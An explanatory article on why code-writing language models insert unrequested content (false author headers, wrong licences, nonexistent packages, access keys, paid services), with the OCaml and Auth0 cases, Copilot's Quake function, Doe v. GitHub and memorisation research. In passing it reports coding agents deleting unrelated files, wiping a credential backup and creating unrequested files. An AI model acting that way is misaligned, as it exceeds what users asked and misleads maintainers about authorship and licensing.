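# Unprompted content in code written by language models: causes and risks

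## How a model comes to write something nobody asked for

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code from requests in ordinary English. The code sometimes contains things the request did not mention, such as an author's name, a copyright notice, a password, a software package that does not exist, or a call to a company's paid service. *Unprompted content* is information in generated code that the user neither supplied nor asked for, and that the task does not require.

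### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket, a run of spaces. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A file of 200 lines takes a couple of thousand of these steps. In symbols, the probability of a whole file $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

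$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c,\, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $c$ is the *context*, meaning everything the model reads before it writes. Each factor also depends on the tokens already on the page. Once the characters `# Author:` are there, most of the probability goes to whatever tends to follow that label in real files. A placeholder like "Your Name" is one candidate and a realistic name is another, whether or not $c$ contains any name. The token that comes out carries no mark of where its probability came from.

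The probabilities come from training. A training program first runs the model over an enormous body of existing text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. For code, much of that text comes from GitHub, the site where programmers publish their projects as folders called repositories. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, an open collection of such code, covers 224 million repositories and more than 110 terabytes. Hugging Face warns that the full version holds files as its crawler found them, so they may include emails, credentials and access keys that were public on GitHub. A second version, meant for training, leaves out near-duplicates and redacts personal data. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* gives its size as roughly 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories.

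Many source files open with a *file header*, a comment that names the author, copyright holder and licence, and a model trained on such files learns to predict headers along with everything else. Some developers try to limit this. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes masking highly repetitive segments during training, such as code headers and configuration blocks, which are informative at first but redundant after many repetitions. The same model was also trained to predict a missing piece of code from the code before and after it.

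After this stage, a model continues text but follows requests unreliably. *Post-training* makes it more reliable by using examples and rewards to shape its responses. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) divides post-training into learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences, and adds a newer variant, common for code and mathematics, in which fixed rules rather than a learned judge check the answer. Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained in all three ways. Qwen Team fine-tuned it on example answers after a checking agent had tried to run the proposed code. A judging model also compared candidate answers in pairs, and the team reports that training on the resulting rankings made Qwen3-Coder-Next better at, among other things, anticipating what users would need next. The team rewarded some specialist versions for code that passed unit tests (small automatic checks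 of a program's behaviour), then distilled the specialists into the released model.

A model that anticipates users' needs will add things they didn't ask for. Qwen Team presents this as an improvement, and it probably is for most users, but the team doesn't report how often the additions are unwelcome.

### What is in the context

In a plain chat, the context is mostly the conversation. A *coding agent* is a model run in a loop with tools that let it read and edit files and run commands, and the user's words can be a very small part of its context. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Their test prompt was 21 characters long. The latest releases wrapped it in requests of between 29,387 and 124,873 characters, so the prompt made up less than 0.1% of each. The agents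 added rules of behaviour, definitions of tools, and facts such as the date and the working directory. A real prompt would be longer, but even one of 500 characters would make up less than 2% of the request. Every file the agent opens after this first request also joins the context.

It is also hard to tell from a log who wrote what. Paixão and colleagues found that two of the agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, record some of their own text under the user's role and sometimes insert a short reply attributed to the model that it never produced. The hidden part also changes over time. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its agent, Claude Code, for its newer models.

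A short instruction file can override a much larger body of existing code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) looked at projects where this file, a page of guidance that developers leave for agents, conflicted with the code already there. Claude Code's choices matched the existing code 7.5% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex CLI's choices matched it 0.8% of the time. Adding one sentence to the context raised these rates to 94.4% and 88.3%.

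### What a request leaves open

No request specifies every detail of a program. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give the example of a function that returns the maximum value from a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The task description does not specify whether to return the largest whole number, the largest number of any kind, or the last string in alphabetical order, yet the function has to return something. Larger programs contain hundreds of such gaps, most of them more mundane, such as what to call the output file, how long to wait for a slow server, or what to do with an empty line.

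Model developers want models to fill these gaps. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling its side effects in the world. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* compares the model to a brilliant new employee who lacks context on the user's norms and workflows. A programmer who had to dictate every variable name and error message would gain little from using a model. So most of what a model adds is ordinary, and the user would complain if it were missing.

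Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well models fill gaps in a prompt. They wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of each prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models did best on format requirements (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%). The models are now old, and none of the tasks was writing code (the nearest was explaining it), so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages. Conventions are easier to infer than facts about one user's situation because they are the same everywhere.

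*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks built from software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where the client's first message left out important details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test on 6% of tasks when it could not ask the client questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Part of the gap between 6% and 49% probably arises because the tests require specific inputs and outputs that no outsider could guess. Some missing details have a right answer that only the client knows, and a model that cannot ask about them will still write something in their place.

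A model will often add the same unrequested content each time it runs. When Richter and Papadakis ran the maximum-value task repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing code that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. Across three models, silent, consistent misreadings like this affected over 10% of tasks in one standard benchmark and 32% in another. Getting the same line from five runs is therefore poor evidence that the user asked for it.

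### A made-up file

Suppose a user gives a model this prompt in December 2026: "Write a Python script that looks up the current temperature in a city and adds it to a CSV file." The model returns this.

```python
# Author: Daniel Hartwell
# Created: 2021-03-14
# Licensed under the MIT License

import csv
import requests
import citycoords_lite

API_KEY = "9f3c1e7ab2d84056"
URL = "https://api.skyfeed.example/v1/current"

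def log_temperature(city, path="temperatures.csv"):
    lat, lon = citycoords_lite.lookup(city)
    reply = requests.get(
        URL,
        params={"lat": lat, "lon": lon, "key": API_KEY},
        timeout=10,
    )
    reply.raise_for_status()
    with open(path, "a", newline="") as f:
        csv.writer(f).writerow([city, reply.json()["temp"]])
```

The user is not Daniel Hartwell and has never heard of him. Skyfeed stands for a weather company that charges for its data, and `citycoords_lite` stands for a package that nobody has published. For each doubtful line, we can ask whether it is true, whether it runs, and who might rely on it.

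| Line | True? | Runs? | Who might rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | No | Yes, Python skips comments | A colleague looking for someone to ask about the code |
| Date | No, wrong by more than five years | Yes | Anyone working out which of two files came first |
| Licence | The user has granted no licence | Yes | Anyone who copies the file on those terms |
| `citycoords_lite` | No such package | No, the script stops here | The user, or an agent that tries to install it |
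| Access key | Unknown: it may be nonsense or somebody's real key | Only if the key is live | The user, and the owner of the account if there is one |
| Skyfeed address | Yes, the service exists | Only with a paid account | Whoever pays the bill |

Running the script reveals the missing package immediately and, once that is fixed, the problem with the key. It never reveals the first three lines, because they are comments and don't affect what the program does. They go unnoticed until a person reads them or a coding agent opens the file and takes them into its context. If the key happens to be live, running the script is misleading, because it works without error while using a stranger's account.

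### Where the boundary runs

The same file contains other details that the user did not mention, such as the ten-second timeout and the file name `temperatures.csv`. These are sensible defaults that fall within the task, so nobody would call them unprompted content. A script that calls a server needs some limit on how long it waits, any reasonable number will do, and choosing 10 seconds instead of 15 affects nobody outside the program.

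The author line is the simplest case, because the script doesn't need an author. The script does need a key if the service requires one, but it doesn't need this particular key, and general knowledge about programming could not produce the right string. An obvious placeholder such as `YOUR_KEY_HERE` would have stayed within the task. Similarly, the script needs weather data from somewhere, but choosing Skyfeed, which charges, commits the user to a cost that nothing in the request suggests they would accept. A useful test is whether the particular value refers to something outside the program, such as a person, a legal permission, an account or a company, that can be settled only by asking the user or checking the facts.

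The test leaves some cases open because whether a line counts as unprompted content depends on its context as well as what it says. If Daniel Hartwell were the user's employer and his name appeared at the top of every other file in the project, the author line would follow a convention that the user had, in effect, supplied. If a coding agent had put the date into the context, the model could easily have written the correct date, but still nobody would have asked for it.

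Researchers also study the broader problem of agents doing more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines actions such as deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of credentials. *Wink* (2026) uses the label "unrequested changes" for edits outside the scope of the user's instructions, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that on system tasks agents created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs. Anthropic acknowledges a milder form in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a tendency to create extra files and add unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that the user did not request. Excess work such as a needless helper function doesn't misstate who wrote the file or cause anyone to be charged. The two problems overlap when an agent creates an unrequested file and puts a stranger's name at the top.

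### Six possible sources

The name in the example could have come from a file in the training data, from an old script in the user's own project or from no particular place, and the finished text would look the same. An unrequested line can have any of six sources, sometimes more than one:

- Training text reproduced: the model writes out a passage that it stored during training.
- Context copied: the line comes from a file or instruction that the model has just read.
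- A blank filled by guessing: the code has a place for a value, and the model produces a plausible one.
- A spurious association: a cue with no bearing on the task makes the line more likely.
- A rewarded habit: post-training gave high scores to answers with lines of this kind.
- An addition by the tool: the coding agent inserts the line itself or instructs the model to write it.

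## Author names, copyright notices and licences that the user did not supply

The weather script is made up, but a very similar author line appeared in a real project in November 2025, at the top of files in a change of more than 13,000 lines.

### The OCaml pull request

OCaml is a programming language with a small, expert community. Developers usually release OCaml programs built with its native compiler, which produces instructions for a particular processor. These programs are hard to debug because the compiler gives the debugger little information about them. DWARF is a standard format for that information. Joel Reymont, an OCaml user who does not write compilers for a living, wanted the compiler to produce DWARF on his Mac and gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Code.

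He announced the plan in a forum thread, *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, and showed two commits (saved changes) dated 13 November that implemented version 4 of DWARF. Another user asked why he had not chosen version 5. Someone also suggested that he instead help with the DWARF 5 support already under way in OxCaml, an extended version of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street. OxCaml's developers planned to bring that support into OCaml itself.

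Reymont carried on and submitted his work as pull request 14369, a proposal to merge his changes into the project. In a second thread, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he explained how he had made it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the code, OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, and Claude fixed the problems Codex found in each review. Codex wrote the last 10% or so, when Claude kept getting stuck. Reymont wrote none of the code but spent several days steering and reviewing. He said he could follow the implementation and asked people to bring any issues to him.

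According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, the headers of the new files listed Mark Shinwell of Jane Street Europe as an author. Shinwell is a real developer who contributes to OxCaml. On 27 November, joshua stein (2025) quoted Reymont's explanation: "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

Gabriel Scherer, one of OCaml's maintainers, closed the pull request. His objections included the legal ambiguity that arises when an automated tool assigns copyright to real people. He would probably have closed it even if the header had been correct, because he also objected that nobody had discussed the design beforehand, the project had too few reviewers for a change of that size, the code would need maintenance for years, and OxCaml's version was already on its way.

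### Where Shinwell's name could have come from

One reply in Reymont's second thread called the change largely a copy of OxCaml's work and listed features that the code of both shared. Both lacked debugging information for OCaml's object system, changed the same internal data structures (called shapes), and printed values through a Python script instead of a plug-in built into the debugger. Shared gaps are better evidence of copying than shared features, because two people solving the same problem will often arrive at the same solution but have less reason to leave out the same parts. These gaps are weak evidence, though, because the object system is an obvious thing to postpone, and Reymont said that he could have had a plug-in written in C++ but didn't bother.

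Reymont also had an AI compare the two bodies of code, and it reported substantial differences. (21CTO reports that Shinwell put the copyright question to the AI, but Reymont says he ordered the analysis himself.) The AI's report is weak evidence of independent work. A model can rewrite a file so that few lines match while keeping its structure, and "substantial differences" is as consistent with that as with independent work.

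If the code did come from OxCaml, Claude may have memorised it in training or read it while working. OxCaml's source was public on GitHub, so parts of it may have been in the training data. One forum user suggested, half joking, that the first version used DWARF 4 because an OCaml pull request from 2016 had used it. Reymont had also tried OxCaml on his Mac before starting, and another developer had since sent him a link to it, so a copy was easy to get. His threads don't list the files that Claude Code opened.

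The name could also have come from OCaml's own repository, where compiler files conventionally have headers and some of these already name Shinwell and Jane Street Europe. Reymont said that when he starts a project like this, he tells the model to follow the practices of the OCaml code base. A model following that instruction would write a header and put a name in it. But other names, especially Xavier Leroy's, appear on many more of those files. Shinwell's name fits code about debugging information unusually well, so OxCaml is the more likely source, whether through training or through the context.

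A pure guess seems the least likely explanation, since it would more probably have produced a placeholder or a common-sounding name like Daniel Hartwell. But guessing and memory can overlap, because a model trained on many files on this subject with Shinwell's name at the top may predict the name for a new file without copying any one of them.

Whether the header was true depends on which explanation is right. If Claude adapted Shinwell's code, naming him was roughly correct, and the fault was presenting the rest as new work. If Claude wrote the code from scratch, the header credited Shinwell with thousands of lines he had never seen. A log of the session could probably show whether the agent had read OxCaml's files, and the tests described in *Tracing an unrequested line to its source* could help narrow down the remaining explanations.

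### A stranger credited with a one-line fix

A smaller case has fewer possible explanations. In *AI slop security engineering*, Joshua Rogers describes reporting a security flaw in a login library from Auth0, a company owned by Okta, and submitting a one-line fix. Three weeks later the maintainer closed his pull request and replaced it with another containing the same fix, saying this preserved the contribution history. The new commit credited someone Rogers had never heard of, by name and email address.

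The maintainer apologised and confirmed that an AI workflow had created the commit and confused the contributor's details. Rogers's own commit did not contain the name or the address. He could not find the address anywhere else online, and the GitHub user with a similar name had apparently never contributed to the company's projects. These facts make it unlikely that the model copied the details from its context, although the workflow may have read files that Rogers could not see. They are also weak evidence against exact reproduction of training text, because a web search does not cover everything a model was trained on. The most likely explanation is that the model made up a name and email in the right format because Git, the program that records the changes, requires an author's name and email for every commit.

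The record was harder to correct than the code. The maintainer added a note to the pull request and promised to update the changelog, but told Rogers that the commit could not be changed. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, including the author, and from the commit before it. Changing an old author line therefore changes the identifier of every later commit, and most projects refuse to do that to a shared history.

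### Copilot and the Quake III function

In the best-known case, from July 2021, the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a clip of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, completing a function from the video game *Quake III Arena*. GitHub had opened a preview of Copilot days earlier. The function estimates one divided by the square root of a number, using an odd numerical constant and a trick with how computers store decimals, and programmers have shared it for years as a curiosity. Copilot reproduced it verbatim, including the original comments, one of which is a swear word. It also produced a copyright notice with the wrong licence and the wrong author, "V. Petkov". The game's developer, id Software, had released the code in 2005 under the GNU General Public License (GPL), version 2.

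Copilot had plainly memorised the function, for reasons covered in *How models memorise and reproduce code*. The notice is harder to explain because people had pasted the function into thousands of projects under many different licences, often without id Software's notice. The text around the function therefore varied far more in the training data than the function did. Copilot may have reproduced a notice from one of those copies or assembled one from several. Either way, a model can reproduce a passage exactly and still give the wrong source for it.

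GitHub later gave users a setting that hides suggestions matching public code. Such a filter catches a verbatim copy of the Quake function but not a false author name above new code.

### How often models name the right licence

*CodeIPPrompt* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is one of two studies that have tried to measure this systematically. It built prompts from code under known licences, collected the models' continuations and scored how closely they resembled the licensed originals. Every model tested, open or commercial, produced some output close enough to count as a potential violation. The study traced the problem to the large share of restrictively licensed code in the training data. Some developers had included such code deliberately, and some of it had got in because programmers copy code between projects and drop or change the licence. This copying is relevant to the Quake case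 because, if the training data already contains the function under a false notice, a model that reproduces the data perfectly will still give the wrong licence.

*CodeIPPrompt* measures resemblance. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether a model gives the correct licence when its code closely matches somebody else's. It sets a threshold for "striking similarity", meaning a match too close for independent creation to be a believable explanation. This is hard to judge for short functions, such as one that reverses a list, because there are few ways to write them. Of the 14 models tested, even the best performers produced strikingly similar code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models failed to give accurate licence information for such code, particularly when the original carried a copyleft licence.

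At those rates, a thousand generated functions would include between 9 and 20 close copies. That probably overstates the risk for an ordinary user, because the benchmark's prompts are for functions that already exist in open-source projects, and most requests at work are more specific. All the models in both studies are old, and the percentages may have changed a good deal in either direction, because newer models have stored more text but have also had more training in how to use it.

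The Qwen Team masks repetitive code headers in training, which should make a model less likely to write false ones. But masking should also weaken any link the model learns between a piece of code and its licence, making it less likely to give the right notice when it does copy code.

### What a wrong notice changes

When the name in a file header is false, questions and bug reports go to someone who can't answer them, and if the code is faulty, that person's reputation suffers. The real author loses the credit, which was Rogers's main complaint.

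A false licence can do more damage, because it changes what the next person thinks they are allowed to do with the code. Open-source licences fall roughly into two groups. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence in the weather script, allow almost any use as long as the notice stays in place. *Copyleft* licences, the best known being the GPL, also require anyone who distributes a program built from the code to offer the whole program's source under the same terms. A company that sells a product containing GPL code without offering the source breaches the licence, even if it does so unknowingly.

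Suppose a model reproduces a GPL function in a company's product. If it adds the correct notice, the company's lawyers can deal with it. If it adds no notice, the licence obligations are hidden, but a careful reviewer may still wonder where such polished code came from. An MIT notice with an invented name is worse, because it gives the reviewer a false source and will also mislead the automatic scanners that many companies use to read licence notices. The reverse mistake, a GPL notice on new code, mostly wastes people's time and may put them off using code that they could have used freely.

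Some projects worry about this even without a confirmed case. OSNews' *OpenBSD and slopcode* describes a dispute over AI-generated code in tmux, a terminal program that OpenBSD includes in its core system. OpenBSD's leaders have long refused code with unclear licensing, and the writer fears that this patch or a later one could bring in GPL code unnoticed. The article gives no evidence that the tmux patch contains GPL code, but nobody can rule it out by reading the patch, because a copied function without its notice looks like any other function.

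An invented copyright notice may also name an owner where there is none. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output to be its author. On that view, a file written entirely by a model may have no copyright holder, and a notice naming Jane Street, Daniel Hartwell or even the user would then be false. Files that a person has substantially edited or arranged may have one, and most real projects contain both kinds.

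### False and missing notices in US law

Section 1202 of title 17 of the US Code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects *copyright management information*, which is the title, author, owner and terms of use that accompany copies of a work. Part (a) forbids supplying false information, and part (b) forbids removing or altering true information, or distributing a work knowing that someone has done so.

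Both parts depend on what a person knew and intended. Part (a) applies only to someone who acts knowingly and with the intent to bring about or conceal infringement, so a user who publishes the weather script without noticing Daniel Hartwell's name is very unlikely to be liable. That would change if the user knew the code came from a GPL project and left the false header in place to hide this. Part (b) requires that the person know, or have reason to know, that the removal will aid infringement. It covers only information already attached to a work, so it does not create a general right to credit, as Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) points out.

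The main test of section 1202 against coding models is *Doe v. GitHub*, which programmers with public code on GitHub brought in 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. The case is mostly about missing notices. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code without the author's name, copyright notice or licence, and gave examples of their own code coming out "essentially verbatim". They originally included a claim under part (a) too, but Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists it among those that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed in May 2023. After further proceedings, one claim under part (b) and two for breach of contract remained.

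Tigar also dismissed the part (b) claim, holding that Copilot's output had to be identical to the original. He then let the programmers appeal that point before the rest of the case went ahead. On 16 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue. But the statute makes it illegal to "remove or alter" information, and Miller read this as applying only to copies that already contain the information. The complaint described Copilot as predicting the most likely completion from statistical patterns, and Miller concluded that it creates new works that never contained the notices.

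The programmers had warned that requiring identical copies would let anyone escape liability by changing a single word, and Miller agreed on that point. According to National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*, the court called "identicality" a misnomer and said that minor cosmetic changes would not necessarily protect someone who copied a work and stripped its notice. An exact match can be evidence that somebody removed a notice. The court also suggested that the claim might have stood if Copilot worked like a search engine, fetching stored copies and showing them without their notices.

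Earlier cases about pictures show how the distinction works. In one, which Khurana & Khurana discuss, somebody reproduced a photograph after cropping out the printed credit. In another, the Ninth Circuit inferred removal because the photographs matched those in a book exactly except for the missing credit. In a third, the court found no removal where a photographer had photographed a mural from an angle that did not show the artist's signature. Under Miller's reasoning, Copilot is closest to the mural case.

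The comparison is least convincing for memorised code. Copilot wrote out the Quake function with its comments, and it seems strained to call that output a new work that never had id Software's notice. It could as easily be described as a stored copy reproduced without the notice. However, the court had only the complaint's description to go on, which was about patterns. A future case with evidence that a model had stored a particular file might turn out differently.

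The judges also considered the size of the damages, and did not want section 1202 claims to displace ordinary copyright claims. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* explains that section 1202 allows damages of up to $25,000 for each violation, while ordinary statutory damages for copyright infringement are capped at $30,000 for each work (the cap is higher for wilful infringement). If a model reproduced one programmer's file a thousand times and each time counted as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million under section 1202 and $30,000 under the ordinary rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the outcome. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the lawsuit an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

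The court did not rule on whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, and the contract claims are still before the district court. It also refused to consider the programmers' "input" theory, that the companies had stripped notices from code before training on it, because the programmers had never corrected Tigar's repeated statements that the case was not about training. That question may well come up again, since a developer who deletes file headers from training data so that its model stops inventing authors would be doing roughly what the programmers alleged.

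Little of this applies to Shinwell's name. By Miller's reasoning, a model that puts a wrong name on newly generated code has not removed or altered anything. Part (a) fits a false name better, but Reymont said openly that a model had written the code and that he hadn't questioned the header, which is very different from intending to conceal infringement. For now, decisions about such headers fall mostly to the maintainers of the projects that receive them.

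### What projects ask of contributors

Some projects have banned contributions made with AI tools. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, did so in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, followed in 2025 on narrower, legal grounds. Its contributors must sign a statement that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence, and the maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly sign it for a model's output while the law was unsettled. This argument is strong for a close copy of GPL code and much weaker for ten lines of routine error handling. A ban also depends on contributors disclosing that they used AI tools.

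LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, allows AI-generated work on conditions, the main ones of which are listed in Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*. Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. They must label work with substantial generated content, for instance in a commit trailer, and they always count as its author. LLVM adopted the policy after a rise in what it calls nuisance contributions during 2025, so the policy has more to do with reviewers' time than with copyright.

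Debian, another Linux distribution, considered something similar. In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum, a former project leader, circulated a draft resolution that would have accepted AI-assisted work if contributors labelled it, understood it and took responsibility for it, including its licence. LWN reported in *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions* (2026) that the discussion had mostly died down by March without a vote.

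OCaml had no clear policy when Reymont's pull request arrived, and one participant in the discussion, whom he quoted, blamed part of the trouble on that. In a later forum thread, *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a developer who maintains OCaml software complained about contributors who hide their use of AI, and about one who rewrote an entire pull request during review. Another poster in the thread cared more about knowing where AI had been used than about excluding it. This poster often reads a package's tests as its documentation, and so wants to know whether a person or a model wrote them. A label lets people who weigh these things differently make their own choice.

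Critics of disclosure rules usually object that the rules work only on honest people. Contributors who label generated work invite extra suspicion and may get a harder review than those who hide it, so the rules can punish the disclosure they ask for. A label on a whole contribution also does not show a reviewer which of its 13,000 lines to distrust. LLVM accepts this limit. It wants labels to help reviewers, and does not intend to track which parts of its code came from a model.

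Labels would not have helped in the OCaml case. Reymont named the models he had used and said roughly how much each had written, but Shinwell's name was still in the files. LLVM's other rule is more relevant. It requires contributors to be able to answer questions about their work, so "Beats me" would not have been an acceptable answer, and contributors have a reason to read the headers before someone else does.

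Labels could still be useful as a long-term record. Anil Madhavapeddy's *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* (2026) would put them in a package's metadata and in the source code itself, so that programs can read them and they can apply to parts of a project. One motive is that the quality of generated code varies so much between models. Another is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. According to the proposal, the article requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text from August 2026, but whether source code counts as text is an open question. If a court or regulator later decides that generated code needs different treatment, a project could use the labels to find most of it, instead of having to rely on the names in its file headers.

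## How models memorise and reproduce code

Copilot could write out the Quake function because its model had memorised it. *Memorisation* means that a model has stored particular training text and can reproduce it closely. This happens only as a side effect of learning to predict the text, and there is no list of stored files to look up, so researchers have to infer what a model has memorised from its output. Their answer depends on how closely the output must match a text to count as a copy, and on which texts they compare it with.

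### What counts as a copy

*Verbatim memorisation* has the simplest test. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if $s$ directly follows some $k$-token string $p$ in the training data and the model, given $p$, produces exactly $s$. The model must use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In their experiments, $s$ was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

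An exact-match test misses a copy with one variable renamed. *Near-verbatim memorisation* uses a similarity score instead. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) use BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how much two texts overlap in sequences of one to four tokens. They count a model's version $x^*$ of a training function $x$ as a near-verbatim copy when its BLEU score against $x$ is at least 0.75.

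Code can also behave identically while looking quite different. To detect *functional memorisation*, Meeus and colleagues have a coding agent run both functions on the same $N$ inputs and compute the share of runs that match:

$$\mathrm{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x,x^*)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{Exec}(x,I_k)=\mathrm{Exec}(x^*,I_k)\right]$$

Here $I_k$ is the $k$-th input, and Exec is everything the run produces, including return values, errors, printed text and changes to files. The bracketed term is 1 if the two results are identical and 0 otherwise. The test requires a score of at least 0.8 and a BLEU score below 0.75, to find code with matching behaviour but different text.

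A model could pass any of these tests without having memorised anything, since matching code can arise independently. *Counterfactual memorisation*, which *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced, deals with this by comparing models that trained on a text with models that did not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition as

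$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\left[L(A(S),x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\left[L(A(S'),x)\right]$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the training data with and without $x$, and $L$ is the model's accuracy on $x$. A list of consecutive numbers scores near zero, since a model can continue it whether or not it has seen that list before. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the original experiments used 400 trained models, and the high scores went mostly to unconventional text, such as passages in capitals, tables and multilingual pages.

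Training hundreds of copies of a large model is too expensive, so Meeus and colleagues instead compare each model with an earlier version of itself, saved before it trained on the code in question. They count a function as counterfactually memorised only if the later version reproduces it and the earlier one does not.

The verbatim and counterfactual definitions of memorisation give different results for licences. A model that can write out the MIT licence has memorised it by the verbatim test, but the licence's counterfactual score should be close to zero, because removing one file that contains it leaves thousands of others. The verbatim test is therefore suited to checking whether a model can write out a text, and the counterfactual test to checking whether that ability depends on one particular file, such as one of Mark Shinwell's.

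### Why repetition matters most

The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, so a small drop in probability per token can greatly reduce the total. If the model gives each correct token in a 30-token line a probability of 0.99, it writes the whole line with probability $0.99^{30}=0.74$. At 0.9 per token, the figure is $0.9^{30}=0.04$. Longer passages require higher probabilities per token. To reproduce a 300-token licence in full 74% of the time, the model must give each correct token a probability of 0.999.

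This arithmetic applies when the program picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Greedy decoding would produce the 30-token line every time in both cases, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the most likely one. A passage that counts as extractable in an experiment may therefore appear only occasionally in ordinary use.

Training on a line once will rarely raise the probability of each of its 30 tokens close to 0.99, because the model uses the same weights to predict millions of other lines. If the line appears in thousands of files, training adjusts the weights thousands of times to make it more likely.

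Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. They grouped passages by how often each appeared in the data, from 2 times to about 900. The share a model could reproduce rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 would add about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. To check whether the models were simply good at guessing, they tested GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on different data, on the same passages. It completed about 6% correctly, against 40% for GPT-Neo.

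Model size and prompt length also had large effects. A model ten times bigger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages, and the biggest model reproduced 33% of them from a 50-token prompt but 65% from a 450-token one. The effect of prompt length probably matters for coding agents, since an agent that opens half of a well-known file gives its model a long and exact prompt for the other half. Size and prompt length mostly determine how much a model reproduces, while repetition has more influence on which passages it reproduces, and therefore on what is likely to appear unprompted.

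Licences are the typical case because people paste them unchanged at the top of many files. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that another family of models, Pythia, could reproduce. They called a passage *recited* if the training data contained at least six copies, *reconstructed* if it followed a predictable pattern such as counting upwards, and *recollected* if neither applied. Recited passages, which included many software licences, were the majority at every model size. The recollected share grew from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest, which had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The leading models are probably far larger, so they may well retain more text that appeared only a few times in their training data.

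### A perfect notice with the wrong name

A licence notice is mostly fixed wording, with a gap for the copyright holder's name. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 files that carry the same 200-token notice with different names in the gap. The most prolific author wrote 200 of the files, and many authors wrote only one.

The wording is the same in every file, so each of its 200 tokens might reach a probability of 0.999. The model would then write the wording perfectly with probability $0.999^{200}=0.82$. The name varies between files. With no other clue, the best prediction gives each name a probability equal to its frequency, which is about 2% for the prolific author and 0.01% for an author with one file. If the user has pasted in code by one of those single-file authors, the chance of a perfect notice with the right name is $0.82\times0.0001$, or about 1 in 12,000. The chance of a perfect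 notice with some other name is close to 82%.

This is an inference from how the models work, and the numbers are invented. Prashanth and colleagues tested only templates that repeat or count upwards, so their results don't cover names. But they found that rare tokens make a passage harder to recollect. Copilot's notice on the Quake function is consistent with the inference.

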